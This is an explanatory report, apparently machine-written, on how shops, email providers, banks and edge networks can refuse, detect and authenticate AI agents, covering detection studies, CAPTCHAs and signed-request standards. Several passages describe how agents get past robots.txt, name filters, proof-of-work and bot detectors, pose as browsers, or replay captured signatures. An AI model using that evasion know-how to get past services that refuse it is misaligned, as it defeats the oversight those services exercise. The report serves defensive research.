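# How websites, software platforms, email providers and banks can refuse AI agents

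## What does it mean for a service to refuse an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as browsing the web, sending email or buying goods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent adapts and works "with little to no human oversight". Many of its actions take place on computers that belong to somebody else. A shop runs the website where the agent places an order, an email provider carries its messages, and a bank moves the money. Each of these services is a counterparty, a party the agent has to deal with, and each can refuse to serve it.

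Counterparty refusal is a service's decision to deny an agent access, an account or a transaction. The service can do this without the help, agreement or knowledge of the company that made the model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that this matters for safety because restricting an agent's interactions also restricts the harm it can do. An agent that has malfunctioned, or that a fraudster controls, can do much less once no service will let it log in, write or pay.

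Long before agents, services were visited by crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages in bulk, for example to build a search index or train a model, without acting for a user on the site. Many of the tools for refusing machines were developed to manage crawlers. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* that these tools fit agents poorly, because agents also fill in forms and complete whole tasks. A fetcher, the part of an assistant such as ChatGPT that retrieves a page when a user's question calls for it, falls somewhere between a crawler and an agent.

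### One errand, several counterparties

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy running shoes. The agent reads a shop's product page, logs in to the user's account there, emails a neighbour to ask if they can take in the parcel, and pays. Firms including OpenAI, Meta and Google already promise agents that book dinner, clear out an inbox or buy shoes, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026).

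The agent requests the product page from the shop's server or, at many large sites, from an edge network, which is a company whose servers sit between visitors and many websites and can filter requests for all of those sites. Either can refuse to send the page. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that some online retailers accept shopping agents, while others, including Amazon, have blocked them.

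The shop can refuse an agent at login by rejecting the sign-in or closing the account. Financial companies have begun to refuse agents at login too. Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) quotes a notice in which American Express warned customers that an agent using their credentials "may no longer be able to connect".

The user's email provider can decline to send the email or cancel the agent's permission to access the mailbox, and the neighbour's provider can reject the email on arrival. The bank or card company can decline the payment. A refusal by the bank affects the user more than a refusal by the shop, because it blocks every purchase the agent might make from that account, not just those from one shop.

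### Who can stop the agent

The user can of course stop the errand by closing the program. Who else can do so depends on where the model runs.

Many agents use a model that runs on its developer's servers. The agent program sends the model a record of what has happened so far, the model returns the next action, and the program carries it out. Each step therefore depends on machines the developer controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a provider can, in principle, monitor use, limit its rate and revoke accounts. Developer revocation is the developer's decision to cut off an agent by withdrawing the model or its tools. It stops the agent's current errand at whatever step it has reached, along with all the agent's other errands.

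Anthropic did something close to this in spring 2026. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that the company had stopped users from running outside agent tools, such as the popular open-source program OpenClaw, on their Claude subscriptions. Users could still reach the same models through those tools if they paid another way. Axios attributed the change to a wider effort by AI companies to control costs, capacity and the use of their models, so it was hardly an emergency stop. But it does show that a developer can change the terms for a whole class of agents in a weekend.

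A developer cannot cut off access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters (the numbers fixed by training) and run it. Tse and colleagues describe the release of such a model as "one-directional", meaning that a developer can later open a closed model but cannot close an open one. As Anthropic tightened its restrictions, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) explained how users who had lost access could keep their agents running with an open model, either on a hosting company's servers or on their own hardware. The hosting company can still end its service, but only the person who controls the machine can stop a model that runs locally.

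In each of these cases, the shop, email provider or bank receives a request, a password or a payment instruction, and can refuse it regardless of which model sent it. This makes counterparty refusal of special interest for open-weight agents, although it affects only those that need something from a service willing to refuse. It is also a narrower power than the developer's, because an agent turned away by one shop can still try another.

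### The four points of refusal

A service can refuse an agent at the network request, the account, the access token or the transaction. These points differ in how much the service knows when it decides and how quickly the decision takes effect.

The network request is the earliest point at which a service can refuse an agent, and it gives the service the least information. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) sorts the signals a site can observe into four classes: the name the visiting program declares in the request's User-Agent line, the network address the request comes from, a fingerprint of technical traits by which a service recognises a kind of software, and the visitor's behaviour over time. The name and address arrive with the first request, so a server can refuse before sending any of the page, but it can judge behaviour only after observing some. In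 October 2026 Chen and colleagues requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under various names. When sites refused the AI names, 82% of the refusals were the standard error code 403 ("forbidden"), 7% were timeouts, in which no answer came, and 3.9% were code 402, by which a site demands payment for the page.

When an agent uses a customer's account, the service also knows who the customer is, what they usually do, and what has happened in the session since login. Closing the account works even if the agent changes its name, address or software between visits, but it also shuts out the customer. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nikita Bier, a product head at the social network X, threatened to ban any user experimenting with OpenClaw-style automated access. A service can suspend an account as soon as it decides to,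 but the decision may take longer because an agent that logs in with its user's password presents the same credentials the user would.

A service can refuse an agent more narrowly by cancelling its access token, a revocable digital credential that lets a program use an account or a programming interface without holding the password. In the errand, the user might have granted the agent a token for the mailbox, and the email provider could cancel that token without affecting the user's own access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes the standard procedure for revoking tokens. It is mainly meant for programs that hand back tokens they no longer need, but it also allows the issuing server to invalidate tokens itself to counter a security threat.

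Under that standard, invalidation is immediate, though some of a service's servers may learn of it later than others. How soon a cancelled token stops working depends more on the token's design. Some tokens are references that the receiving server must look up with the issuer each time, so a cancelled token fails at its next use. Others are self-contained, and the receiving server checks them without asking the issuer. A cancelled token of this kind can keep working until it expires, unless the service has built a separate way to notify its servers. Many services could shorten that period by issuing short-lived tokens that need regular renewal. Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes a single request that would cancel all the tokens a user has granted at a service and force the user to log in again.

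The last point at which a service can refuse an agent is the transaction, where it judges a single action rather than the visitor. A bank that receives a payment instruction knows the amount, the payee and the account, and can decline that payment while allowing others. To stop the payment, it has to decide before the money moves.

Banks that worry about agents making payments are also trying to stop them earlier, when they log in. Jeremy Barnum, the chief financial officer of JPMorgan Chase, said in October 2026 that some agents move money by using a customer's login details and reading the screen. He called these methods unsafe, and the bank is trying to block them, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the technology site Engadget.

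### Wishes and blocks

Many services say that they do not want agents but do nothing to stop them. The oldest way to do this is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists the automated visitors that should stay away and the pages they should avoid. It dates from 1994 and cannot block a visitor that ignores it. The formal standard, the IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and that "are not a form of access authorization". Marro and colleagues observe that the large search engines have consistently obeyed such files, while programs built to harvest as much data as possible often ignore them.

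Terms of service state more pointedly what a company wants. Pattison and colleagues list Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* among the companies whose terms restrict automated access, and eBay forbids unauthorised agents from buying on a user's behalf. These terms do not stop a request from going through, but they give the company grounds to close the account or go to court afterwards.

An enforced block works whether or not the visitor cooperates. It may be an error code, a limit on the rate of requests, a closed account, or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs). A site's robots.txt often doesn't match what the site blocks. Chen and colleagues found that 62% of the sites whose robots.txt disallowed a fetcher still served it the page. They also found that 88% of refusals came from sites whose robots.txt had not disallowed the fetcher, so checking only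 robots.txt would miss most of the sites that refuse fetchers.

A site's request that agents stay away can still work when the agent respects it. Chen and colleagues gave Anthropic's fetcher 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation of it. The sites blocked the real fetcher on only 2% of those pages, but the fetcher itself declined to retrieve 14%. That second category covers robots.txt rules and other opt-outs.

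### One agent, one operator or all of them

Refusals also differ in how many agents they cover. The narrowest covers a single agent instance, Chan and colleagues' term for one running copy with its own user, tools and history. Cancelling the token in the shoe errand would stop only that instance. A wider refusal covers every agent from one operator, the company that offers the agent. For example, according to an account summarised by InternetUA, Amazon deliberately restricts Meta's shopping agent Muse. The widest refusal covers every agent, or every visitor that looks automated.

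Broad refusals are common on the web. Of the 4,705 sites that Chen and colleagues tested, 1,522 refused at least one of eight AI names, and about half of those (726) refused all eight. 350 sites refused only the crawlers that collect training data, and 16 refused only the fetchers that act on a user's request.

Sites sometimes refuse agents by accident. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) distinguishes deliberate bans from security measures and from cases where a site mistakes an agent for a scraper. Walmart's bot checks have stopped Meta's Muse even though the two companies are partners, and Walmart said it had not designed the checks to do so.

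Marro and colleagues blame the lack of a middle option. A site's operator can block all automation or build a full system of logins and keys for programs, but there is no standard way to tell an AI travel agent that it may look up seats and must not pay without a person's approval. They propose a small file, similar to robots.txt, that states such rules. Like robots.txt, it would only request compliance, but services could then concentrate their blocks on agents that break the rules.

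Refusing agents broadly also costs a service money. Galilee, Papper and Galloni point out in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that an agent "has a paying human on the other end", so a shop that blocks the agent turns away a customer. They write for Cloudflare, which sells tools for admitting some agents and refusing others, so they have an interest in the argument. It still seems right for shops, but less so for publishers that depend on advertising, because agents don't look at advertisements.

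### Recognition

A service can refuse an agent without the developer's help, but it must first recognize the agent. At present, it often can because the agent identifies itself. Chen and colleagues tested this by running the same software from the same network address under different names. When the program identified itself as ChatGPT's fetcher, 21% of sites refused it and another 5% served an altered page. The refusal rate was 5.7% when it used the name of an invented research bot and 0.5% when it used the name of the Firefox browser. In a smaller sample, 61% of the refusals under AI names disappeared when the program identified itself as Chrome.

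The sites refused the program partly because it could not prove its identity. It claimed to be ChatGPT's fetcher but did not come from OpenAI's addresses, and Anthropic's real fetcher obtained 77% of the pages that sites had refused to its imitator. Published addresses help a large company's fetcher gain access, but a person running an open-weight agent at home has no such proof to offer and has a clear incentive to claim the agent is a browser. Pattison and colleagues similarly point out that an agent with valid credentials but no identification looks just like a malicious bot.

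The central difficulty for counterparty refusal is that some agents do not truthfully declare themselves. A service can easily refuse those that do. To stop the others, it must either recognise them by traits they have not disclosed or refuse every visitor it has not positively approved, a policy called default-deny. Default-deny does not require the service to detect agents, but it produces false positives by turning away people and permitted programs that cannot prove what they are.

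## How well can a service detect an agent that does not declare itself?

Browsing agents, which operate websites through a web browser, have many traits that can reveal them even when they do not declare themselves. In laboratory tests from 2026, classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples to categorise visitors) distinguished ordinary browsing agents from people almost without error after about a minute of typing and clicking. The defences that websites commonly run did far worse against similar agents. Most of the laboratory results also come from tests with a few dozen human volunteers or fewer.

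### What a server receives, in order

The first information a service receives about a visitor is its network address, which indicates roughly where the connection comes from and which company runs the network. Reputation services list addresses that belong to data centres or have a history of abuse, and these lists catch some agents that run in the cloud. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six browsing agents to their own test sites in early 2026. A reputation service classed 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses as data-centre addresses, but only 1% of Skyvern's, although Skyvern also ran in the cloud. An agent running on its user's computer shares the user's address, so a service cannot use the address to tell them apart.

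A service can next examine the opening message of the encrypted connection. The browser and server have not yet agreed on a method of encryption, so the browser sends an unencrypted list of the methods and options it supports. The contents and order of this list depend on the software that sent it, so a server can reduce the list to a short code and compare it with the codes of known programs. Simple download scripts are easy to recognise this way, but browsing agents mostly run real browsers. The agents that Fayolle and colleagues ran on local machines often sent the same opening message as the researchers' own copies of Chrome.

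The browser then sends the request, with headers stating its name and version, its user's preferred languages and the kind of content it expects. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded six agents on a website they had built and found contradictions in some of these headers. AutoGen, for example, usually gave different browser names in two headers.

Once the page has loaded, a script on it can query the browser for the screen size, installed fonts, number of processor cores, time zone and dozens of other traits, which together make a browser fingerprint. ChatGPT Agent consistently reported 13 cores and a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels, an unusual combination for a personal computer. An agent that runs in its user's browser reports the traits of the user's own machine, so those traits don't distinguish it from the user.

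The same script can also record keystrokes, scrolling and pointer movements for as long as the visitor stays. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with human volunteers and found differences that are obvious to anyone who looks for them. The agents clicked buttons without first moving the pointer across the page, and they scrolled in jumps. Some agents pasted whole answers into a field, and those that pressed keys one by one mostly did so less than a hundredth of a second apart. The volunteers typed much more slowly and far less evenly.

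A service has only its weakest evidence when an agent arrives and must wait for the strongest. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a classifier that used behaviour alone kept improving for about three minutes, and the agents typically finished a whole task within that time. Adding browser traits cut the wait to about one minute. A shop could still use the result at the checkout, but a publisher that wants to keep agents away from its articles would already have sent the text.

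### How much each signal is worth

Most of these studies report an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the visitors labelled as agents that really are agents. Recall is the share of the real agents that the detector labels as agents. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is closer to the lower of precision and recall. For example, a detector with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 0.64. When a classifier must identify the particular agent, researchers usually calculate an F1 score for each agent and average them.

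Wang and colleagues ran seven agents 1,000 times each on a purpose-built website, where the agents booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Five were commercial products, including OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and two were the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 human sessions. A classifier had to identify each session as human or as the work of a particular agent. It reached an F1 of about 0.82 using browser traits and 0.999 using behaviour.

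Much of the error behind the 0.82 score came from confusing Atlas, Browser Use and Claude, which shared some of the same test machines and therefore reported the same traits. A shop that wants to refuse all agents does not need to tell these three apart, so the score is too low as a measure of how well it could detect them. But the score may also be too high, because no volunteer's browser matched an agent's in this experiment. Wang and colleagues caution that this reflects their set-up, in which the volunteers brought their own computers. On the open web, an agent often runs on the same machine that its user browses with.

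Fayolle and colleagues and Kang and colleagues also trained classifiers on each kind of signal separately:

| Signal (F1 score) | Fayolle and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 0.54 | – | – |
| Opening message of the encrypted connection | 0.42 | – | 0.74 |
| Request headers | – | – | 0.79 |
| Browser traits | 0.93 | 0.82 | – |
| Behaviour | – | 0.999 | 1.00 |
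| All the study's signals together | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The columns are not strictly comparable because each study tested a different set of agents and programs. Within each study, though, signals from inside the browser were much more useful for detection than signals from the network.

### CAPTCHAs and proof of work

A service that is unsure about a visitor can set a test, such as a CAPTCHA. CAPTCHAs have developed from distorted letters into picture puzzles and small games. Newer versions such as Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile score the visitor's browser traits and behaviour in the background, often without showing a puzzle, so they are detectors as much as tests.

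In proof of work, the server sets the visitor's computer a calculation that is hard to solve but easy to check (Xu and Li, 2026, *Proof-of-Agentness*). This does not distinguish people from machines, but it slows a crawler that has to do a calculation for each of millions of pages, while hardly affecting a person who opens one. An agent that books one flight has about as little computation to do as a person's computer would, so there is little reason to expect proof of work to stop it.

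Fayolle and colleagues tested both methods, and some simpler ones, on nine defended copies of a small website. Seven copies each had one type of defence: a robots.txt file, a filter on the name the program declares, reCAPTCHA, a puzzle from the company Prosopo, the proof-of-work tool Anubis, Turnstile, and Cloudflare's free bot-blocking settings. The other two combined several of these. To succeed, an agent generally had to read the live page and submit a form with the right contents.

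All six agents got past the robots.txt file, the name filter and Anubis. The Prosopo puzzle was the most effective single defence. Browser Use, Crawl4AI and Skyvern never solved it, and ChatGPT Agent solved it but got stuck at Turnstile. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, which both ran on a local computer, passed all nine sites, although Claude for Chrome did so with only one of the two models tested.

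Yet the researchers' classifier recognised these same agents with an F1 of 0.99. All six, including the two that no defence had stopped, left combined fingerprints that differed from those of the human visits. The information needed to recognise them was therefore available, but the deployed defences did not use it or did not act on it. One likely reason is that a commercial product has to avoid refusing its clients' customers, while a laboratory classifier's mistakes turn no customers away. Some defences also had a narrow scope. Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode let even simple download scripts through, apparently because it blocked only traffic from known data centres and the scripts came from a university.

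Wang and colleagues got a similar result with Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. Six of their seven agents completed the tasks with the controls on. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is on its list of verified bots, so it probably recognised Manus because Manus identified itself. The test therefore does not clearly show the controls detecting an undeclared agent. The controls did somewhat better in Fayolle and colleagues' test, blocking Crawl4AI in its default mode and Browser Use in its stealth mode. The Browser Use traffic came from data-centre addresses that Cloudflare had blacklisted.

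Cloudflare has since turned to behaviour to detect bots. Its *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) announced in July that a new script would evaluate visitors and update their bot scores throughout a session. *Introducing Precursor*, also from Cloudflare, explains that modern automation is "increasingly capable of appearing legitimate in short bursts", so a single check on arrival misses too much. This agrees with the laboratory findings on behaviour, but both laboratory tests of Cloudflare's products took place before Precursor's release.

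Other researchers have tried to design better puzzles. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reported in February that people solved its puzzles 98.8% of the time, while the agents it tested mostly failed. Agents often looked at the right part of the puzzle but then took the wrong action, such as pressing submit instead of dragging a piece. They used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are several releases old, so the gap may have closed since.

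### Detectors that know only people and bots

Many existing detectors, designed with mechanical scripts in mind, sort visitors into humans and bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such classifiers on human sessions and simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three labelled 30%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. The fourth caught every agent session, but it relied on incidental features such as missing scroll events.

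The researchers then added a third label for agents and retrained three types of classifier, ten times each on different samples. None of the classifiers missed an agent session in any run.

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the detectors fail because they have only two labels for three kinds of visitor. Their results also support a simpler explanation: the three detectors that failed had never been trained on agents. One classifier with two labels missed nothing, and the researchers acknowledge that a detector trained to count agents as bots would catch them too. A site that wants to keep out all automation could therefore keep its two labels and add agents to its training examples of bots. The third label is useful to a site that wants to treat agents differently from scrapers.

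In the same study, two features were enough for the classifiers to catch every agent session: the rate of pointer movements and the variation in how long clicks last. The classifiers did not need the rhythm of pausing, reasoning and acting that the researchers had expected agents to show. The useful traits came from the software that operates the browser for the model. This suits a service that objects to any automated browser, but the result may not extend to agents that control the browser through different software. Choudhary and colleagues tested only one such tool and one company's model.

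Xu and Li sorted visitors to a test shop into the same three kinds, using 720 visits by twelve people, six types of bot and three types of agent. Their classifiers were right 95.8% of the time on average on shopping tasks that were not in the training data. That is a good result for unfamiliar tasks, though twelve people is a very small sample.

### Telling one agent from another

A service that wants to refuse one agent but keep serving others, for instance after a product malfunctions, has to work out which agent is visiting. Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three conventional crawlers. They could identify all the agents correctly from behaviour but not from network signals, because the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked almost the same at that level. A classifier that used only the encrypted connection or the headers never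 identified Google's. With all signals combined, the F1 score passed 0.6 after three requests. That may justify a closer look at a visitor, but it is a poor basis for refusing one.

Identifying the model behind an agent is harder. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded 14 models, most of them open-weight, as they answered questions on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. All the models used the same agent software, the program that passes screenshots to the model and carries out its clicks. A classifier could often identify the model from its clicks, scrolls and their timing, with F1 scores ranging from 0.45 to 0.96.

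When the models ran in different agent software, the classifier did little better than guessing. Training it on both programs brought the average F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The fingerprint therefore depends on both the model and its software. A service that learns to recognise a dangerous model in one program may not recognise it in another, and anyone can write a new program for an open-weight model.

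### From the laboratory to the open web

All these classifiers did best on material that resembled their training data. Wang and colleagues measured this by training on two of their three tasks and testing on the third. The F1 score using behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the agents used the same machines in training and testing, so part of that gain may come from recognising the machines.

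Unfamiliar agents are a bigger problem, because new ones appear all the time and researchers may never see a private one. Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time and tested whether the classifier could tell that the missing model was new. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, most models scored above 0.6, and the highest score was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when the classifier knew it, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. However, this test compares agents only with other agents. An agent that matches no known product may still look quite unlike a person, and Wang and colleagues think some of the differences they found will carry over to new agents.

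The samples of people also lack the variety of a real site's visitors. Wang and colleagues' volunteers were all undergraduates at one university. The human visits in Fayolle and colleagues' study came from two of the researchers' own Linux computers, and Kang and colleagues' 30 participants used a researcher's laptop. Choudhary and colleagues had thousands of human sessions, but in all of them people were solving CAPTCHAs, with no typing or scrolling. Their result held when they removed the features this might distort. People who navigate by keyboard, use a screen reader or let a password manager fill in forms also make few pointer movements and enter text in sudden blocks, so they are probably the people a behavioural detector is most likely to mistake for agents.

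Some evidence comes from tests of automated browsers in general on real sites. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites with four browser set-ups. About 15% of the sites blocked a version of Chromium that runs without a visible window, and about 7% blocked each of the other three set-ups. They attribute 82% of the blocks to bot detection. Most popular sites evidently let an automated browser in, though they may be stricter at login or checkout than on the pages these browsers visited.

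The agents in most of these studies also did not seriously try to pass as human, and early attempts to do so had limited success. Fayolle and colleagues found that the stealth modes some agents advertise often made them easier to detect. Choudhary and colleagues tested agents that imitated people with increasing care, and their classifiers still caught every session. When Lugoloobi and colleagues altered their agents' behaviour, the existing classifier got much worse, but retraining it on the altered behaviour restored most of its accuracy.

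In the more recent *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (November 2026), Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues reported that an agent they had built to avoid detection gained access in 89% of cases on a benchmark of protected websites, and that publicly released agent detectors classified its behaviour as human. The near-perfect scores therefore apply to agents as their makers ship them, and a service should not assume they hold against an operator determined to get in.

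Retraining can help a service detect a new agent, but only if it has examples of that agent. It can generate examples of a popular product by running the product itself, but it may have none of a fraudster's private agent until after the fraud. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* argues that detection can still work by making evasion more expensive, because imitating a person over a visit of many pages costs more than passing a single test. The added expense may well deter people who run bots in bulk for small gains, but it is less likely to deter someone who needs only one agent to get into one valuable account.

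### The people a detector turns away

Even a good detector can lead a site to refuse many people. Suppose that a site receives a million sessions, 5% of them from undeclared agents, and that its detector catches 70% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. If the site refuses every flagged session, it stops 35,000 of the 50,000 agents but also refuses 9,500 of the 950,000 people, so about one refusal in five falls on a person.

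These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the first of them. If agents are rarer, the same detector does much worse:

| Share of agents in a million sessions | Agents stopped | Agents missed | People refused | People refused per 100 agents stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35,000 | 15,000 | 9,500 | 27 |
| 1% | 7,000 | 3,000 | 9,900 | 141 |
| 0.1% | 700 | 300 | 9,990 | 1,427 |

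From the top row to the bottom, the number of agents to catch shrinks, but the number of people refused barely changes because almost everyone is a person in every row. When agents' share is below about 1.4%, the site refuses more people than agents. The detector's F1 score falls from 0.74 in the top row to 0.12 in the bottom one, although the detector itself is the same. This is another reason to be careful with the laboratory scores, since agents produced about 93% of the sessions in Wang and colleagues' data.

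The share of undeclared agents is hard to measure because the services that would have to count them cannot reliably detect them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Precursor to catch bots by watching entire sessions* (2026), Cloudflare puts bots at roughly 57% of web requests. But that figure covers all bots, including search crawlers and others that declare themselves, and a single crawler can make a huge number of requests. The share must also vary widely between sites and between pages.

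A site where agents make up 1% of sessions might be willing to refuse one person for every ten agents it stops. To meet that ratio, the detector above would have to cut the share of people it wrongly flags from 1% to about 0.07%. The laboratory studies are too small to show whether any detector achieves this. Wang and colleagues kept a fifth of their sessions for testing, about 109 of them human. Even if a classifier makes no mistakes on 109 human sessions, the usual 95% confidence limit allows a true error rate of up to 2.7%. For Kang and colleagues' 30 people, the limit is nearly 10%. Both calculations treat every session as independent. Each of Wang and colleagues' volunteers contributed several sessions, so the limit for that study should be higher than 2.7%.

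A service can reduce the harm by testing flagged visitors instead of refusing them. If the site in the first row used a puzzle that 98.8% of people solve, as in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, about 114 of the 9,500 flagged people would fail it. But agents that solve the puzzle would also get in, so if half of the flagged agents could solve it, the site would stop 17,500 agents instead of 35,000.

A service can accept more mistaken refusals when they do less harm to the people refused. A person turned away by a news site can read the news elsewhere, but losing access to a bank account may leave them unable to pay the rent. A bank therefore needs much stronger evidence than a news site before it refuses a visitor, and it has more reason to ask for proof of identity than to guess from typing and pointer movements.

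## Can a service require visitors to prove who or what they are?

A service can ask visitors to prove what they are instead of inferring it from their behaviour. An agent can prove that it belongs to an operator the service has dealt with before, and a person can prove that they are real without giving their name. But none of the main proposals can prove that a person is operating the browser at that moment, rather than an agent using that person's credentials.

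### How an agent signs its requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard by which an automated visitor signs its requests cryptographically. It relies on a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone can use the matching public key to check those signatures, but not to forge them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the steps:

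1. The operator publishes its public key in a small file, called a key directory, usually at a fixed path on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent signs the name of the site it is visiting and the address of the key directory, together with a creation time and an expiry time.
3. The agent sends the request with the signature and the directory's address in the headers.
4. The site fetches the directory, finds the key and checks the signature. It stores a copy of the directory for later requests.
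5. If the signature is valid, the site applies its own rule for that address: it can admit the agent, limit its rate of requests or refuse it.

This would have stopped Chen and colleagues' imitation of ChatGPT's fetcher, because they could not have signed as OpenAI without OpenAI's private key.

A valid signature proves only that someone who holds a key from that directory signed the request. Meunier and Major write that it shows "nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A site can tell who runs the agent only if it already knows who owns the directory's domain. It would probably recognise OpenAI's domain, for example, but not one that a stranger registered yesterday. The signature also does not identify the model, so an operator could replace a well-tested model with an untested one and the signatures would remain valid.

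If the signature covers only the required minimum, which is the site's name and the directory's address, anyone who captures it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. For example, someone could capture the signature from an agent's visit to a shop's product page and attach it to an order. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, and an agent can prevent much of this reuse by also signing the page address and the type of request.

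### Who signs so far

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the subject. The group planned to submit its authentication standard for approval in April 2026, according to its charter page, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. It adopted Meunier and Major's proposal as its own draft only in September, so the standard is well behind schedule.

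Some companies have already adopted Web Bot Auth. In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* announced that Cloudflare would recognise "signed agents", which act for individual users and use Web Bot Auth to sign their requests. The first were ChatGPT agent, the open-source program Goose, and Browserbase and Anchor Browser, two companies that rent out browsers for agents to use. According to the blog explainer *web-bot-auth*, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel also check signatures, and Google is experimenting with signing.

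For signed agents, the agent's infrastructure or browser platform provides the signature. Browserbase serves many AI companies, so a site that refuses its signature refuses all of those companies' agents. Meunier and Major's draft lets the agent and the browser company each add a signature, so a site could refuse one agent and still serve the others.

If a program that runs on users' own computers contained its maker's private key, any user could copy the key and sign requests as the maker. The maker would instead have to keep the key on a server and sign requests there, or let each user publish their own key.

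### Revocation by withdrawing recognition

A service that recognises an agent by its signature can later refuse it by the same means. If a shop admits an operator's signed agents and they begin placing orders that nobody wanted, the shop can block the address of the operator's key directory. Every agent that signs with those keys then loses access at its next request.

An edge network could do this for many sites at once. Lee promised Cloudflare's enterprise customers a single rule for all signed agents. If Cloudflare stopped classifying an agent as signed, the agent would lose any access the rule had given it.

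The operator can also withdraw a key, for example after a thief has copied it, but this takes longer because Meunier and Major's draft contains no way to notify sites. The operator deletes the key from its directory, and each site keeps accepting the key until its stored copy expires, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's example. Taking the whole directory offline does not help, because sites are supposed to keep their stored copy when they cannot reach the directory. This rule prevents a technical fault at one operator from locking its agents out everywhere.

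Withdrawing recognition affects only agents that chose to sign. A blocked operator can publish new keys at a new address and return under a new identity, or stop signing and visit as an ordinary browser. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised". The IETF's charter also leaves out telling non-participating bots from people.

How much this hurts an operator therefore depends on how much it gained from being recognized. A company such as OpenAI would lose access that its customers pay for, and it could not easily pose as somebody else. A person running an open-weight agent at home would lose nothing, because they never had any special access.

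Meunier and Major argue that a site can learn nothing about a sender from a missing signature, and for most traffic they are right. People's browsers do not sign requests, so an unsigned request could come from a person even if every honest agent signed. But if most honest agents signed, a missing signature would be some reason to suspect a request that already looked automated.

### IDs, tests and rules for agents

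A service that handles money may want to know more about an agent than the address of its keys. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for AI systems and finds them most justified where those systems make financial transactions or contact people. An ID could also carry verified claims about the agent. In *AgentDID* (2026), an issuer checks, for example, an agent's benchmark score or its compliance with data protection rules, and signs the result as a credential. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry where a bank could check such credentials and trace an agent's owner, much as it now looks up a company before lending to it.

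A credential describes the agent that the issuer examined, and the service usually cannot tell whether the same model is still running. Xu and Li note that even an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity. Operators may also be able to get new IDs easily, so a service that blocks one ID may soon be dealing with the same operator under another. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that one operator can create many agents that appear independent, and that no current standard prevents this.

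Xu and Li's proposal, Proof-of-Agentness (October 2026), tests whether a language model is taking part. The service sends the visitor a report of about 820 words, filled with randomly chosen facts, and asks a question about it. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, with median times between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds. Two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly.

A forum for agents could use this test to keep out scripts that post junk, though a script could use a model to pass the test and then continue without it. The test is of little use to a service that wants to refuse agents, because an agent could give a wrong answer on purpose. The test also does not show who runs the model.

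The permission manifest that Marro and colleagues proposed in January 2026, a file called agent-permissions.json, can set specific rules for honest agents. One example rule lets an agent press a "Post" button at most ten times an hour, and another has agents add "_bot" to the name of any account they create. The file proves nothing about a visitor, but it could work well with signatures. A site that withdrew recognition from an agent could cite the rule the agent had broken and the signed requests that broke it.

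### Proving that a visitor is a person

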